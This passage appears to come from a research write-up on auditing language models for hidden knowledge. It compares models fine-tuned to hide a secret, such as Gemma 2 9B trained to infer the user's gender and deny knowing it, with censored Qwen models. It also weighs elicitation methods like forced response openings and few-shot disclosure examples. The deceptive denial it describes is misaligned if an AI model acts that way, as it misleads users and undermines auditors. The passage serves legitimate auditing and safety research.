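Experimenters who plant a secret in a model know the correct answer for certain, can control how strongly the model shows it, and have a nearly identical model without it. They usually have none of these advantages when a model withholds knowledge because of how its developer trained it. The censored Qwen models are more realistic because nobody trained them to be test subjects, but their answer key came from another model's answers, and no version of them lacks the facts in question.

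Tests on planted secrets and tests on natural ones can rank methods differently. In the study by Cywiński and colleagues, a forced opening nearly solved two of the planted secrets, while filling the prompt with examples of disclosure barely helped. On the larger censored Qwen model, 16 truthful examples helped more than a forced opening did. The examples, models and scoring all differed, so the origin of the secret may not explain the reversal. But a ranking based on planted secrets may not hold for natural ones.

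Making planted secrets harder to find doesn't show that a result will hold for other models. Activation oracles may fail on a distilled model for reasons unrelated to how a commercial model would hide information. Szablewski and colleagues expect behaviours learned earlier in training to be harder to detect, but they altered only one late stage. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which kind of training best matches the difficulty of auditing future models, and they advise testing tools on models trained in many different ways.

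The most useful evidence would come from testing the same method, without changing it, on both planted secrets and a natural case, where no researcher designed the secrecy. Tests on planted secrets can show how often the method succeeds and how often it produces false confessions, and a test on a natural case can show whether it still helps outside that artificial setup.

### A claim limited to the tested models

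"Forced openings reveal hidden knowledge" goes well beyond the experiment on the user's gender. A claim limited to the tested models would be:

Two versions of Gemma 2 9B were fine-tuned to infer the user's gender and deny knowing it. Forcing their responses to start with an opening chosen using separate questions raised a small auditor's accuracy on direct questions from 50.5% to 95.5%.

Each detail in that sentence is something the experiment didn't vary. The researchers would have to repeat the test on other base models to drop "Gemma 2 9B". They would need models that acquired the secret in other ways, but use it as strongly as the fine-tuned ones, to drop "fine-tuned". And they would have to explain why the same method reached only 4.3% on the secret word to replace "the user's gender" with "hidden knowledge".
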